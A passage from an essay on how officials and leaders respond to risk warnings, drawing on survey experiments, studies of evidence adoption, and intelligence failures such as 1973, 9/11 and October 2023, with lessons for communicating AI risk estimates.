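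Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. An estimate of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If statements given 90% are true 58% of the time, the average is 0.58 × 0.01 + 0.42 × 0.81, or about 0.35. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

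Officials were overconfident whether they used words or numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, not much better than the 62% for statements they gave a 95% chance of being true. This overconfidence matters much more than the choice between words and numbers.

These were quick survey answers, mostly about facts rather than forecasts, and Friedman presents them as evidence about intuition. Officials who have time to analyse a question may do better. One earlier study he cites found that forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were, if anything, too cautious. But overconfidence was even greater in the surveys' few forecasts, and a busy minister's first reaction to an AI warning is likely to be intuitive.

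Overconfidence affects both the experts who give warnings and the officials who receive them. An expert who is 90% sure that a system is dangerous probably deserves less trust than the figure implies, and so does an official who is 90% sure that it is safe. Friedman also found that officials tend to believe whatever statement they are asked about. He asked some for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%. Someone asked for the chance of an AI takeover may therefore give too high a figure because the question names the takeover. The experts in MIT's Delphi study could not make this mistake, because they had to divide 100% among five levels of harm.

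Friedman reduced some of the officials' overconfidence by having a random group of them read a two-minute text, which explained that earlier participants had been too sure of themselves. Their average score was 0.274, better than the others' 0.291, mainly because they gave less extreme answers. Under the cost-loss rule, a change like this would matter most to people who are almost certain that nothing will go wrong, because the threshold for preventing a very large loss is usually low. If the threshold is 5%, a minister whose estimate rises from 2% to 6% crosses it, while one whose estimate falls from 90% to 75% stays above it and makes the same decision.

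### A study or a local expert

The closest test of formal evidence against expert advice comes from international development. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) surveyed 172 people who work on public programmes. About half were government officials from low- and middle-income countries ("policymakers"), and the rest were "practitioners", mostly World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank staff. Most were attending workshops on programme evaluation, so they were probably keener on formal evidence than their colleagues.

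Each question described two imaginary programmes to raise school enrolment, and participants chose the one they would recommend. Each programme came with a study that had found a rise of 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. The studies also differed in method, location and the width of their confidence interval (the range of effects consistent with the data). A local expert either recommended the programme or did not.

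Because the researchers varied all these features at random, they could estimate how much of a programme's estimated effect policymakers would give up to get each one. Each extra percentage point of effect multiplied the odds that a policymaker would choose a programme by 1.05, and an expert's recommendation multiplied them by 1.30. It takes about 5.4 extra points to raise the odds by that much (1.05^5.4 ≈ 1.30), so policymakers valued the recommendation as much as about 5.4 percentage points of effect.

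| Feature of the programme | Points that policymakers would give up | Points that practitioners would give up |
|---|---|---|
| A local expert recommends it | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| The study comes from the same country, not another region | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| The study is a randomised trial, not observational | 3.8 (could be chance) | 5.8 |
| The confidence interval is ±1 point, not ±10 | 1.4 (could be chance) | 6.2 |

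These amounts are large compared with the median effect of 36 programmes that paid families to keep children in school, which Vivalt and colleagues put at 5.1 points. The average policymaker here might choose a programme that raised enrolment by 5 points and had a local expert's support over one that raised it by 10.

The estimates are also rough. The 5.4 is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a result this large up to one time in ten if recommendations had no effect. Its 95% range runs from slightly below zero to about 11 points. *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025), which covers only the 156 people who answered at workshops, reports lower figures for policymakers: 5.0 for the expert and 5.8 for the study from the same country, both significant only at the 10% level.

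Every programme came with a study and the expert's support was an extra, so this did not directly compare a study with an expert. Policymakers seemed to value that support about as much as a local study, and perhaps more than a better research method. They may have had good reasons, since a local expert may know that a programme will fail because there are no teachers, which a foreign trial can't show. Vivalt and colleagues say that researchers disagree about how well local experts predict results, so it is hard to say whether officials trusted them too much.

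For a warning about AI, the closest equivalent of a local study might be an assessment of a country's own power grid or a company's own model rather than of AI in general. If the preference for local evidence extends to AI, a modest risk estimate for a country's own hospitals could persuade its health minister more than a global estimate of catastrophe, even if the global figure came from more careful work. An endorsement from a respected national scientist might also make the global estimate more persuasive. Vivalt and colleagues found no clear sign that a local study made the expert's advice less valuable to policymakers, though their sample was too small to rule this out.

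### Do officials notice rigour?

A careful risk model should persuade people more than a sloppy one, but only if they notice the difference. In the enrolment experiment, a study that found a rise of 5 points with an interval of ±10 was consistent with anything from a fall of 5 to a rise of 15. An interval of ±1 around the same estimate meant that the programme almost certainly worked. Practitioners would accept an estimated effect 6.2 points smaller to get the narrow interval, whereas policymakers' preference for it was too small to distinguish from chance.

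Ignoring the interval is sometimes reasonable. Someone who cares only about the average result can reasonably pick the higher estimate, and the cost-loss rule also uses a single probability without the spread around it. But a large effect from an imprecise study is more likely to be a fluke, so it should shift people's views less. In a separate experiment that Vivalt describes, she and Aidan Coville asked 400 policymakers, practitioners and researchers what they expected a programme to achieve, showed them study results and asked again. All three groups changed their views too much when the results were imprecise and too little when they were precise. They did take some account of precision, because they gave a programme less money when its interval was wide.

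In a follow-up study, the amount people would pay for the same precision depended on whether they saw it as a 95% interval, a 99% interval or a sample size. Vivalt suggests that sample sizes may be easier to interpret. AI risk modellers usually report intervals, but officials might more easily understand a statement like "nine experts, who disagreed by a factor of ten".

Rigour mattered even less in the largest experiment of this kind. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (*What policymakers want*, 2026) asked 1,713 employees of American cities and counties to imagine working for a fictional city that wanted to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. The employees saw summaries of two programmes at a time, with up to 15 facts about each, and said which, if any, they would recommend.

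Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Evidence from a randomised experiment raised the likelihood by 2.2 points compared with evidence from a focus group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Increasing the number of people studied from 20 to 5,000 added 3.2 points. Favourable politics added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics, and being able to use existing processes added 5.4 compared with needing new staff or money. Officials gave a large effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from an experiment.

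Officials also rated an evaluation that reported a large effect as more trustworthy than an otherwise similar one that reported no effect. If the same happens with harms, officials may trust a model that predicts a 10% chance of catastrophe more than one that predicts 0.1%, which would reward modellers for alarming results. That is a guess, because the experiment involved programmes that helped people.

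Wording also mattered. Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. In the fictional city, where 6% of renters faced eviction, a fall of 1.5 percentage points was also a fall of 25%. AI modellers face the same choice. In the earlier ransomware example, AI help raised an attempt's chance of success from 3.0% to 6.3%, which a modeller could truthfully call a rise of 3.3 percentage points or of 110%.

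Only 0.7% of the 227,721 employees whom Spohn and colleagues emailed responded. Almost three-quarters were Democrats or leaned that way, and only 2.5% held elected office. People who answer a survey about evidence presumably care about evidence more than most, so self-selection is unlikely to explain why rigour had little effect on them. The format may partly explain it, since people skimming fifteen facts will probably look for the result first, but officials also skim at work.

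Spohn and colleagues used a language model to check what 15,995 research documents reported. About 88% described their method, but only about 30% gave the programme's cost and fewer than 12% discussed its political context. AI risk models have a similar gap when they estimate the loss from an attack but not the cost of a safeguard or who would oppose it.

### Evidence summaries written by AI

Some AI risk models use a language model in place of human experts, and the workshop of risk modellers predicted that policymakers would trust such estimates less. A study of 813 Italian policymakers offers some support. Burlacu, in *GenAI*, reports that they strongly disliked summaries of scientific evidence produced by AI alone, even after taking account of savings in time and money. They preferred a summary that AI wrote and experts reviewed to one by either AI or experts alone.

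According to the preregistered plan for the experiment in *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli, 2025), participants imagined that they had a budget for a research summary and three months to write a policy proposal. They chose between two summaries eight times. Expert summaries cost €1,000 to €4,000 and took two weeks to two months, while AI summaries cost €250 to €2,000 and took a day to two weeks. Half the participants read that the AI had been specially validated, meaning that someone had compared its summaries with those of human experts, and this made them more willing to accept AI's involvement.

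A check against human experts raised acceptance, which is encouraging for risk modellers. Murray and colleagues have already made such a check by comparing their simulated cybersecurity experts with nine real ones, though the results were mixed. But choosing which summary to buy is different from acting on it. In forecasting experiments by Himmelstein and Budescu, people's stated preference for human or computed advice had no effect on how far they followed it. An official who would rather not commission an AI-made risk estimate might still respond to one they received.

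### What mayors and cities actually did

Almost all of these officials chose between imaginary options. Two studies followed real policies, and both concerned letters to the public.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with a national association of local governments in Brazil. The researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32% of towns whose mayors were not invited were sending such letters, and attending the session had raised the likelihood by 10 percentage points. If the invitation made no difference to mayors who stayed away, it raised adoption by about 4 points across everyone invited.

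In this experiment, presenting formal evidence changed what governments did as well as what officials believed. But the policy was cheap, easy and good for the towns' finances. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain recommendation without research might have worked as well, so the experiment can't show whether the evidence itself persuaded the mayors or whether they only needed someone credible to suggest the letters.

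The same researchers tested the beliefs of 764 local officials, who could spend lottery tickets to learn what a study had found about early childhood programmes. They valued the findings at about $36 on average. They valued studies with larger samples more and gave them more weight, which suggests they cared about rigour at least a little, although about a quarter didn't change their view at all. They did not prefer studies from poorer countries to studies from the United States. This seems to conflict with the enrolment experiment, but none of the choices in Brazil included a Brazilian study, and in the enrolment experiment a study from a neighbouring country counted for no more than one from a distant region. Officials may distinguish only between evidence from their own country and evidence from elsewhere.

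American city officials often don't act on evidence even when it is local and they helped produce it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, traced 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve things such as bills and reminders. City staff had helped design the letters, and legal and political objections had been dealt with beforehand, but the cities kept using the tested version in only 27% of cases.

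Adoption hardly varied with the trial results. Cities adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked, 25% of those with a positive but uncertain effect, and 25% of those that had made no difference or made things worse. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), in a policy brief with the same title, report that 118 researchers and practitioners had predicted much larger differences, with rates of 47%, 23% and 11%. With so few trials, chance could hide a real effect of the evidence. The gap between the top and bottom groups is 5 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a 21-point gap in favor of the bottom group to a gap of about 31 points in favor of the top group. Cities also adopted the versions with the largest effects more often than those with the smallest, 38% against 17%, though this too could be chance.

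Whether the city already sent the letter clearly mattered. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time when the trial changed an existing letter or email, and 12% of the time when it created a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a letter only has to change the words, but someone has to take responsibility for a new one. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful versions, the employees ranked having their leaders make it a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. If the cities had adopted every version that worked, the average improvement would have been three times as large.

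The staff had received and understood the findings. Of the 15 who said they remembered the results years later, 14 recalled them correctly. Most cities still did nothing. VoxDev reports similarly discouraging work by Michelle Rao, who found no overall relationship between evaluation results and later government spending.

The same obstacle may matter for AI. A company that already reviews each system before release could add a test to that review fairly easily, but a government with no agency that can order a pause would have to create one first, however good the risk model. This is a reason to set up the procedure before a warning arrives, whether the warning is based on a model or an expert's judgment.

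### From school enrolment to catastrophe

The officials in the enrolment experiment had to pick one of two programmes. A leader who receives a warning can always do nothing, which is usually the main alternative to acting. An experiment without that option may show which evidence officials prefer, but not whether any of it would get them to act. The American survey let people reject both programmes, but the city was fictional, so rejecting them had no real consequences.

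The probabilities were also unlike those in most AI warnings. In the hostage story they ran from 35% to 95%. No official in any of these experiments had to weigh a 1% or 0.1% chance of an enormous loss, a kind of risk people have less experience with. An official who gives little weight to precision when the question is whether enrolment will rise by 5 points or 10 might care much more about precision when acting on a model would mean shutting down an industry. Or they might use the uncertainty as a reason to reject the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

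The enrolment experiment, the American survey and the studies of mayors and cities also concerned the benefits of a programme, not the risk of harm. Officials who choose a weaker programme on a local expert's advice lose some of the benefit, but they could lose far more by ignoring a sound warning because the expert is unworried.

No heads of AI companies took part in these experiments. The Brazilian mayors resemble them in often being able to decide alone. But sending reminder letters brings in more tax, while holding back an AI system means giving up the money it would have earned. The same 45 minutes of evidence would therefore probably have a smaller effect at an AI company than the 10-point effect it had on the mayors.

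## Intelligence warnings and the leaders who received them

Intelligence services warn governments about disasters that have not happened yet, and heeding these warnings often means taking expensive action on uncertain evidence. They therefore resemble warnings about AI more closely than tax reminders do. Surprise attacks also tend to lead to inquiries, whose members can read the original documents and judge whether the analysis was weak or a leader was unwilling to act on it.

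### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. For days, Israeli intelligence officers had watched both armies gather at the front. In late September, King Hussein of Jordan had told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian troops were in position to attack. Shortly before the war, the families of Soviet advisers began leaving Egypt and Syria.

Israel's Military Intelligence gave its estimate in words. In a bulletin on 5 October, its analysts listed dozens of signs of Egyptian preparation but concluded that the probability of an Egyptian attack was low. Eli Zeira, the head of the service, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could reach Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Egypt had held several exercises before, and he thought the troops at the Suez Canal were there for another.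 He had also been right that spring, when the army raised its alert against his advice, at considerable expense, and no war came.

*50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that many people inside Military Intelligence warned of the danger and that Zeira ignored them. One of them, a young officer in Southern Command named Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers in the first days of October arguing that the exercise could be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass the papers on, so the cabinet heard a confident estimate and little of the disagreement.

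Israel could have called up its reserves, who made up most of its army, or struck first from the air. The night before the attack, an Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Within hours Meir approved the call-up of about 100,000 reservists. She refused an air strike because Israel would need American help and she did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. More than 2,300 Israeli soldiers died in the three weeks of fighting.

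Most of this failure lay in the analysis, since Meir acted quickly once she heard that war was certain. A written breakdown of the low estimate of war risk might have helped her earlier by showing how much it depended on one belief about Egyptian aircraft, and she could have asked Zeira how sure he was of it. But Zeira was very sure, and he would have supplied the probability for that belief.

### The United States, September 2001

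The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that warnings of a major al-Qaeda attack had poured in during the summer of 2001. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the commission that "the system was blinking red". On 6 August, President George W. Bush's daily briefing included an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item on Osama bin Laden or al-Qaeda in his briefings that year, and the first about an attack inside the country. The article mentioned hijackings but gave no probability, date or target. Bush told the commission that he had taken it to be historical.

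Some officials doubted the whole stream of reports. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, wondered whether al-Qaeda was only testing how the United States would react. Most officials who believed the warnings expected an attack abroad and acted there, closing embassies and moving warships out of port. Friendly governments arrested suspects. The commission found that agencies at home had no direction from above and no plan to carry out.

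Some useful precautions at home would have taken little effort. The aviation authority's no-fly list held 12 names, while other government watchlists held tens of thousands. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had followed two of the future hijackers to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000. Officials put both men on a watchlist in late August 2001, but nobody told the airlines, and they boarded under their own names.

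Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA's counterterrorism analysts had not worked through how al-Qaeda might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. A fault tree that started from that harm would have led back to passenger lists and cockpit doors, and a manager could have used it without any probabilities. This is easy to see in hindsight, but in the summer of 2001 it would have been one of dozens of trees, including ones for truck bombs, poisons and attacks on ships. Leaders had just evacuated embassies because of vague reports, but they had no equivalent routine for airports, and better analysis alone would not have created one.

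### Ukraine, February 2022

American and British officials began warning allies in the autumn of 2021 that Russia was preparing a full invasion of Ukraine. In November William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow to tell the Russian leadership that the United States knew of its plans. The American and British governments then took the unusual step of publishing much of their intelligence. By early December newspapers had reported an American estimate that Russia could attack early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops, and in January the British government named a politician whom it said Russia was considering as Ukraine's new leader. Most of these warnings described the risk in words, such as President Joe Biden's "distinct possibility" of an invasion in February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

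The French and German governments doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right, and that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia far too much. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Europeans were also wary because they remembered 2002, when Washington and London had confidently and wrongly claimed that Iraq had banned weapons.

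Governments that believed the warning could send arms, prepare sanctions and move their citizens out. Britain flew in about 2,000 anti-tank missiles in January, while Germany offered 5,000 helmets. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had the most to lose whether or not he acted on the warning. He complained in January that talk of war was causing panic, and he told the *Washington Post* that August that an open warning to his people would have cost the economy $7 billion a month.

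Several governments received much the same warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in much the same form, but only some acted on it, so the form can't explain the difference. Distrust of the source explains part of it, as do differing views of Vladimir Putin's motives. The doubters correctly expected the invasion to be ruinous for Russia, but wrongly assumed this would deter Putin. They had some reason to be sceptical, because the Americans did not show allies all the secret material behind their conclusions. Many American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

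### Israel, October 2023

Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. Israel already had a version of their plan, which its officers called "Jericho Wall". According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, intelligence officers found an early outline in 2018 and told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about it, and Military Intelligence obtained a detailed operational version in May 2022. Accounts differ on what Israel knew in between. The German broadcaster DW reports that the military found its intelligence service did not know of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered carrying it out.

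Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force Hamas hoped to build one day. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the division's intelligence officer is considered to have firmly rejected the scenario. Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan, and some of them repeated their warnings in the last weeks before the attack. Southern Command's worst-case scenario for an attack without warning had several dozen fighters crossing at six to eight points, far fewer than the plan called for.

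In July 2022, Ynet reports, the head of the army's operations division ordered preparations for a war based on the "Jericho Wall" plan, but nobody carried them out. A conference summary that November devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to the idea of a large above-ground attack, which it described as a "raid". Herzi Halevi became chief of staff in January 2023 and did not learn of the plan until the war had begun. Southern Command took the plan more seriously in the months before the attack, but people at one meeting suggested returning to it after the holidays.

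The army could have put more companies on the border or struck Hamas first. Striking Hamas would have broken with a policy of sparing its members to keep it apart from another armed group, Islamic Jihad. Adding troops would have had much smaller drawbacks. Yet in the published accounts, officers argue about whether Hamas intended to use the plan, and nobody asks how likely an attack would have to be before a few extra companies were worth the expense. With a loss that large, the cost-loss rule would probably have justified them at a probability of 1% or 2% a year, even if no attack seemed imminent.

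Assigning groups to challenge the prevailing view did not help either. Shortly before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to do this, but at the end of September they mostly agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader in Gaza did not want a war.

A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 internal investigations and interviewed 80 officials. Its official summary denies that the army lacked information and holds that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The panel noted that investigators had not examined how the army handled "Jericho Wall", as i24NEWS's *IDF review panel systemic and long standing failures caused Oct 7 catastrophe* reports. A committee under another retired general, Roni Numa, examined that, but its mandate left out politicians. Meir's government set up an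 independent commission within a month of the fighting in 1973, but three years after the 2023 attack there was still no independent account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7* (2026). The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that a bill to create a commission won initial approval on 25 November 2026, by 65 votes to 50, and needs three more readings. Much of what is public therefore comes from the army's investigations of itself and from leaks.

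On this evidence, Israel had better information and less internal disagreement in 2023 than in 1973. Bar-Joseph contrasts the two years by saying that most of the directorate was wrong in 2023. Warnings also stopped lower down, so the head of the army never saw the plan and could not act on it.

### Specific warnings and willing listeners

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, the political scientist and former naval intelligence officer Erik Dahl compared cases in which a warning prevented or blunted an attack with cases in which it did not. He concluded that, to succeed, a warning must be precise and tactical enough for someone to act on, and the leader must be willing to listen.

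Dahl's clearest pair of cases comes from the Pacific war. In 1941, American officers analysed and reported information about the danger of a Japanese carrier attack on Pearl Harbor, but commanders were not receptive. Six months later, Admiral Chester Nimitz believed his codebreakers' warning about an attack on Midway, and the US Navy ambushed the Japanese fleet. For terrorist attacks, such as the 1998 bombings of American embassies and the attacks of September 2001, Dahl puts more of the blame on a lack of specific information.

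Midway is also a good example of how to win over a sceptic. Some officers in Washington doubted that the target, which appeared in Japanese messages as "AF", was Midway. The codebreakers had the base broadcast a false report that its water plant had broken down, and soon read a Japanese message that "AF" was short of water. This settled the argument better than any probability would have. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an experiment that tests a particular doubt. If an executive does not believe that novices can use a system to write working malware, researchers can give it to some novices and see whether they succeed.

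Calling leaders receptive because they acted only restates the result. Receptivity helps explain their action only when there is separate evidence of it, such as a habit of consulting intelligence officers before the crisis. Dahl's other condition, precision, is easier to check but is a problem for AI warnings. A warning that a particular system will do a particular thing next week will usually come too late, if it comes at all, because most of the measures that people want against an AI takeover take months or years. Christiano's warning was meant to leave time for them.

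Meyer, De Franco and Otto doubt that leaders' closed minds are the main problem. For *Warning about War* they studied how the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The warnings came from journalists and charities as well as diplomats and analysts. Meyer suspected from the start that scholars exaggerate how good the warnings were and underestimate how hard it is for an official to know whom to believe (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019).

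The three researchers conclude that whether a warning persuades depends largely on the type of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the warner and the recipient. An expert can do little about most of this in the week of the crisis, because a relationship with officials takes years to build and has to start before there is anything to warn about. Meyer also hopes that clearer claims would make it possible to hold leaders accountable when they reject a warning from a trustworthy source, so a written risk estimate could be useful even if it persuades nobody at the time.

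A study of famous failures alone, like Betts's, can make good warnings look much less effective than they are. Suppose that there are 100 rigorous warnings and 100 vague ones, that half of each kind are true, and that leaders heed 80% of the rigorous ones and 40% of the vague ones. If heeding a true warning prevents the harm, 10 disasters will follow ignored rigorous warnings and 30 will follow ignored vague ones. A historian of the 40 disasters would find that a quarter of them followed a rigorous warning, and might conclude that rigour doesn't help, although leaders heeded rigorous warnings twice as often. Histories of failure also leave out leaders who rightly ignored a false warning. Hardly anyone would remember Zeira's correct judgment in the spring of 1973 if he hadn't been wrong in October.

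All four cases here are disasters, chosen because inquiries and historians have studied them closely. They can show how warnings fail but not how often. Dahl's comparison of failures with successes is better evidence on why some warnings succeed and others fail.

### Putting numbers on war

Intelligence services have tried several times to replace words with calculation. Zlotnick's *Theorem for Prediction* describes a simulation that the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence designed in the summer of 1967 to model mathematically how analysts make predictions in a crisis. Psychologists' laboratory work had suggested that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at drawing a conclusion from all of them together, so analysts would judge each item and a formula would combine their judgments.

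The formula is Bayes' rule, which also updates Bayesian networks. By the mid-1970s the CIA's Office of Political Research was using it in regular reports on the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between China and the Soviet Union, and a war between Israel and its neighbours. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst considers the remark 99% likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80% likely if it isn't. The new probability is (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12%. One such remark barely changes the estimate, but eleven independent ones of the same strength would raise it above 50%.

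Analysts sent in items of evidence, a coordinator circulated the full list without names, and each analyst rated every item independently, much as in the Delphi method. The printed report contained the evidence, a graph of the probabilities over time and the range of disagreement. When analysts disagreed, readers could often see which item they disagreed about.

Schweitzer reports that readers liked these reports and found them thought-provoking, though he suspected that the graphs and the brevity might explain this more than the method did. He does not mention any decision that the reports changed, and he was describing his own office's project. None of the wars the reports covered broke out during the periods studied, so the method correctly predicted peace but was not tested on an attack. The reports took at least three days to produce, too long for a crisis. A few analysts adjusted their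 ratings to get the result they wanted, until the office stopped attaching names to the calculated lines and gave people a separate chart for their hunches.

Bayes' rule might not have prevented Israel's surprise in 1973. Suppose an analyst starts with a 2% chance of war and sees troops massing at the canal. If the analyst thinks that sight is 90% likely before a war and 90% likely during an exercise, the probability stays at 2%. If the analyst thinks it is only 30% likely during an exercise, the probability rises to about 5.8%. The result depends on what the analyst believes about exercises, though using the rule makes that belief visible to a colleague who might object.

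The CIA also paid academics to build statistical models of state failure, in a project that began in 1994 and was later named the Political Instability Task Force. Jack Goldstone and his colleagues published the best-known result in 2010. Their model used a country's type of government, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination to distinguish countries heading for civil war or collapse from stable ones two years ahead, with more than 80% accuracy.

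This was a real achievement, but the model's warnings are hard to act on. Suppose that 4 of 160 countries are heading for a crisis, and that the model is right about 80% of those countries and 80% of the rest. It will flag about 3 of the 4 and about 31 of the other 156, so only about one in eleven of its warnings will be true. The flagged countries are still almost four times as likely as the average country to have a crisis, which might justify a cheap precaution in each, such as a larger embassy staff, but not sending troops to all 34. A model of AI disasters would have even fewer past cases to learn from and would have the same problem with false alarms.

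### A report for a foreign minister

In early 1975, after the shock of the 1973 war, Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted his own view of what would happen if peace talks with Egypt failed. The CIA expected dire consequences, and he was sceptical. Zvi Lanir, who worked in the ministry, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who later won a Nobel prize, prepared a report for him that included a set of probabilities. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes that report.

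They listed 22 events that might worry an Israeli leader, such as war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan. Graduate students then interviewed 19 analysts, academics and ministry staff for about three hours each. The interviewees estimated how likely each event was to happen before the end of 1975 if the talks succeeded, and if they failed for each of several reasons. The report had fewer than 2,000 words and included a short summary of the arguments alongside the numbers.

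The main finding was that failure would make war more likely. The ministry's director-general looked at the estimate for war with Syria and remarked, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." This response would shock a decision analyst, because if a full-scale war would mean Israeli losses of 1,000 in some unit, a rise of 10 percentage points adds 100 to the expected loss. Allon politely called the probabilities interesting, but he found the useful part to be a few judgments and arguments that surprised him and made him think harder.

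Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis because the readers cared so little about the numbers. When he and Lanir went back to the report decades later, they found that the numbers had been bad as well. The experts had said that failed talks would raise the chance of war but would not affect the chance that the Jordanian or Saudi regime would fall, though a war would obviously have shaken both. Asked for the probability of an event if the talks failed, they had answered an easier question, whether failure would directly cause it. (The error in this instance may have been small. If failed talks made war 10 points more likely, and war made a regime's fall 30 points more likely, the effect they missed was 3 points.)

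AI risk models depend on the same kind of question. SaferAI's experts, for example, estimate a gang's success from the hardest task that an AI system can solve. A system that can solve that task can probably do many other things too, and experts will miss the effect of those other abilities if they consider only how that one ability helps the gang directly. Lanir and Kahneman gave their experts elaborate instructions, but the mistake still went unnoticed for about thirty years.

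### Accurate forecasts that went unused

Unlike the ministry's readers, who saw numbers with no track record, American intelligence agencies later had forecasts whose accuracy they could check, but they still made almost no use of them. From 2010 to 2020 the agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, in which staff traded points on whether events would happen. If a contract that pays 1 point for a North Korean nuclear test costs 0.6, the market's forecast is about a 60% chance of a test. More than 4,000 people made about 190,000 forecasts. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 ordinary intelligence reports, asked experienced analysts to translate the wording into probabilities, and found that the market was more accurate than the reports. A separate research programme, which asked people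 directly for probabilities and gave more weight to the best forecasters, was more accurate than the market.

One insider estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in all the years it ran. It closed when its funding ended in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these platforms, from regional analysts to a national security adviser, to find out why.

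| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Leaders' lack of interest | 56% | Officials did not see what they could do with a probability |
| Ignorance of the platforms' accuracy | 48% | Analysts and officials did not know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new tool |
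| Lack of transparency | 8% | People discounted a method they did not understand |

Some analysts had reasons to fear the platforms, since a market gives junior and senior analysts' views equal weight and keeps a record of who was wrong. One interviewee said that people usually look for new sources only after a disaster like the September 2001 attacks. Another had assumed the forecasters were bored staff without real jobs.

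One interviewee explained the lack of interest by saying that most big decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Under the cost-loss rule, this is correct if the threshold for acting is 5%, because both figures call for action, but wrong if the threshold is 30%. A person presenting the forecast could explain where the threshold lies, but a market price comes without that explanation. Friedman's earlier experiments had shown that percentages can change what officers say they would do, so decision makers may be indifferent to numbers partly because they receive them as one more item in a pile of reading.

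Only two of the 25 blamed a lack of transparency, which suggests that a visible breakdown would not overcome much resistance. But when the researchers asked what should accompany a forecast, most wanted to know the method, the participants or the evidence. One said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. Readers may therefore want a breakdown once they are paying attention, but it may be a weak way to get their attention.

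Samotin and colleagues found their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and personal contacts, so the interviewees probably favored forecasting. The researchers' main question was how to make future platforms last, and they inferred the obstacles from the remedies people proposed. The percentages measure what informed insiders believe, and those beliefs could be wrong.

The remedy they liked most was a powerful sponsor, since analysts would have a reason to provide the forecast if a senior official asked to see it in every report. Sixty percent supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement, although some feared that people would treat the rule as a formality. One thought that a few stories of a forecast changing a leader's decision would help more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

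### How the three views fare

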